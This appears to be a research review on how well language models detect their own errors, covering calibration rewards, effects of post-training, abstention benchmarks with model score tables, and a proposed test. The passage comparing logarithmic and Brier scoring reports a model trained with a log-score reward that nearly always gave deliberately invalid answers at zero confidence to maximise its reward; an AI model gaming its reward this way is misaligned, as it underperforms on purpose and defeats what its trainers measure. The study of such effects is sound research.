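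Confident errors may also look like confident knowledge inside the network. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) slightly disturbed the input to three open models and measured how far their hidden states moved. If confident errors were fragile, the states should have moved more on questions with confident wrong answers than on questions with confident correct ones. The difference was at most about 0.13 standard deviations, and its margin of error included zero. However, Okutomi sorted the questions by the answers of a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the three models may have got some of the supposed errors right. The study is only weak evidence about how a model represents its own mistakes.

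### A reward for correct answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to teach error detection with reinforcement learning. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses how uncertain it is and states a confidence $c$. The reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

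$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of $c = p$, and that reward is $p^2$. For example, an answer with $p = 0.6$ earns 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, and 0.2 if it states 1. Since $p^2$ is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, the model can't increase its expected reward by choosing a worse answer just because it can predict how that answer will be graded; a deliberate error with zero confidence earns nothing.

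The logarithmic score works less well than the Brier score when combined with a reward for correctness. Its penalties are so large that a model with less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a guessing game with five possible outcomes. A model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while one trained with the Brier score guessed correctly 34.4% of the time and was well calibrated. This didn't happen when they trained on ordinary questions, where the logarithmic version was only slightly worse.

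In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotPotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs of source text. It was then tested on HotPotQA and on six other datasets covering facts, science, common sense and mathematics. The classifier in the third row is a separate model trained to judge the answers of the model in the second row.

| Training | HotPotQA: correct | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: correct | AUROC | ECE |
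|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration and discrimination, with little or no loss of accuracy. Almost all of the discrimination carried over to the other sets, but much of the calibration did not.

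Results varied widely around these averages. On trivia questions the AUROC was 0.73 and the ECE 0.06. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the model was right only 12.1% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.34. Its Brier score was 0.24, worse than the 0.11 that a constant confidence of 12.1% would have scored. The model clearly beat a constant equal to its own accuracy on only one of the six unfamiliar sets, the trivia questions. The constant has an unfair advantage, because choosing it requires graded answers from the same set. Even so, the comparison shows that a model's confidence can rank its answers fairly well on a new subject without matching their overall accuracy.

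Part of what the model learned may also have little to do with its own knowledge. Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each training question, so a model can learn to lower its confidence when it sees that a paragraph is missing. The AUROC was 0.80 on test questions altered in this way and 0.69 on unaltered ones. A prompt that asks a chatbot for a stranger's birthday contains no such clue.

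The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to discuss uncertainty did. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.03 on HotPotQA, which rose to 0.09 when it skipped the discussion. Including the discussion lowered the ECE of the model trained only on correctness from 0.37 to only 0.34. Damani and colleagues also tried giving half a point for declining to answer, which is an open rubric with a threshold of 0.5. When they later asked that model for its confidence, the ECE was 0.31, probably because it had learned about only one threshold from the reward.

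A reward based on rank did better at ranking than a Brier reward in the comparison by Luo and colleagues, so a Brier reward isn't the best choice when ranking is the only goal.

### What ordinary post-training does

Most developers who train models to reason reward only correct answers. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for nearly every answer, so its confidence gave almost no information about which answers were wrong. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was equal to its error rate, 0.37 on HotPotQA and 0.46 on the other datasets.

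The ECE on HotPotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, even though discrimination got slightly worse, because the model was still nearly certain of everything but more of its answers were right. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The same correctness reward did little harm to Qwen3-8B, a newer model that had already been through post-training. Its ECE on other sets barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.62.

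Post-training can also destroy the information in repeated answers. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA. All ten were grouped as the same answer on 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B, and on 28.5% for the post-trained version. On those questions, agreement is always 1, so it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The model's uncertainty about individual tokens was still somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.60.

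To find the cause, Liu compared successive versions of one model. The share of unanimous questions was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better-rated one. But another model trained in a similar sequence ended at only 0.5%, so the effect depends heavily on the details of the training.

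The size of the effect also depends on how the answers are grouped. In Liu's main test, all the answers to a question fell into one group for 40% of questions when grouped by shared word pairs, and for 79% when grouped by similarity in meaning. The comparison between versions of a model is more reliable than any single percentage.

If trained confidence on unfamiliar questions mostly follows consistency, as Yax and colleagues found, then post-training that makes a model more consistent leaves less signal for calibration training to use. In one comparison that fits this, Damani and colleagues took the model already trained for correctness and used the Brier score to train only its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence. The ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The Brier score was 0.24, about what the model would have got by always stating its average accuracy of 62%.

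However, the separate classifier reached an AUROC of 0.66 on answers from the same correctness-trained model. Some information about the errors was therefore still available, and the classifier, which started from the base model, detected it better. Developers who want informative confidence may do better to train for it alongside correctness rather than afterward.

### Knowing more or abstaining better

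Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and only a little by getting better at detecting which facts they lack. Benchmarks that let a model decline to answer give some evidence on this.

*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced a corrected version of SimpleQA. As *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, describes it, the set has 1,000 questions, and each reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. If a model attempts a share $a$ of the questions and gets a share $r$ of all questions right,

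$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+a}$$

Attempting one more question raises a model's F1 score on average only if its chance of being right is above half its current score. A model with an F1 of 0.7 should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.35. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both accuracy and the share of attempted answers that were right, so its lead didn't come from greater caution alone. Models with search tools scored almost perfectly, so the benchmark is useful only for testing what a model has stored.

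AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors more heavily. Its index is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Declining scores 0 and the penalty for an error is 1, so a model should answer only if its chance of being correct is above 0.5. A model with an F1 of 0.7 and a confidence of 0.4 in its answer should decline under this scoring but answer on SimpleQA Verified.

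The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't get right. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that, at launch, GPT-5 was right on 39% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions (81% of the other 61%), which gives an index of about −10. Only three models scored above zero on the index.

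A low hallucination rate alone isn't a sign of good judgment, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. In the Artificial Analysis results from August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The next table compares models from the same company. The accuracy figures are published. The other columns are calculated from accuracy and either the index or the hallucination rate, with every reply that was neither right nor wrong counted as declined. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 come from Artificial Analysis's results of March and April 2026, and those for the two Claude Fable models come from its results of August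 and September.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 41% | 5% | 13 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% | 10 | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 74% |

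GPT-5.5's gains over GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5's gains over Claude Opus 4.5 fit the argument of Yona and colleagues. Both newer models got many more questions right and declined fewer. Claude Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Claude Fable 5 but also made slightly more errors, so their indexes are the same.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, got about as many questions right as Gemini 3 Pro and roughly half as many wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined 23% of the questions at random, its share of right answers would have dropped from 54% to about 44%. So Gemini 3.1 Pro must either have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong or have learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it withheld.

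GPT-6 Astra, which led the benchmark in September 2026 with an index of 44, also seems to have gained partly by abstaining. Its accuracy wasn't among the three highest, so it was at most 65%. To score 44 with that accuracy, it must have declined at least 14% of the questions, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. The claim that progress comes mostly from storing more facts is therefore too broad for the latest models. These comparisons assume that the benchmark stayed the same, and Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1.

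Scores like these don't measure how well a model separates its errors from its correct answers, because they leave out how often the withheld answers would have been right. Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA figures for GPT-5-mini allow an estimate. When the model was free to decline, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. When told that only correct answers would count, it answered more questions but got only about 9% of the extra ones right. If we treat answering as high confidence and declining as low confidence, the AUROC is about 0.73, which is clearly better than chance but at the low end of the range Yona and colleagues found in the literature.

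### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would use only answers that a model gives consistently, because consistency can't distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. Researchers could collect short factual questions on many unrelated subjects, sample 50 answers to each from one model, and keep the questions on which all 50 agree. They would then pair right answers with wrong ones that the model gave with nearly the same probability. Leading models make many of these consistent errors, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on SimpleQA.

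The researchers would train the model's confidence on half of the subjects with a Brier reward, keeping its answers fixed so that it couldn't improve by learning new facts. They would then measure the AUROC of its confidence on the other subjects. Confidence based only on consistency would score about 0.5. With 700 right and 700 wrong answers, the margin of error around that value would be about 0.03, so the test could detect even a small ability to recognize errors.

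A second model, trained on the same questions, answers and grades but without access to the first model's hidden states, would serve as a control. If it predicted the first model's errors equally well, the first model would have learned which kinds of questions and answers tend to involve errors, which any outside observer could also learn. The first model would have to outperform the control to show that it has information about its own errors that an outside observer lacks.

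The test should also include the base and post-trained versions of each model, at several sizes. An AUROC that rose steadily with size would suggest that larger models will be better at detecting their errors. If it stayed near 0.5 at every size, more training on confidence would not remove consistent errors on unfamiliar subjects. Developers would have to reduce those errors by adding knowledge or by having the model check its answers, even those it is sure of, against outside sources.
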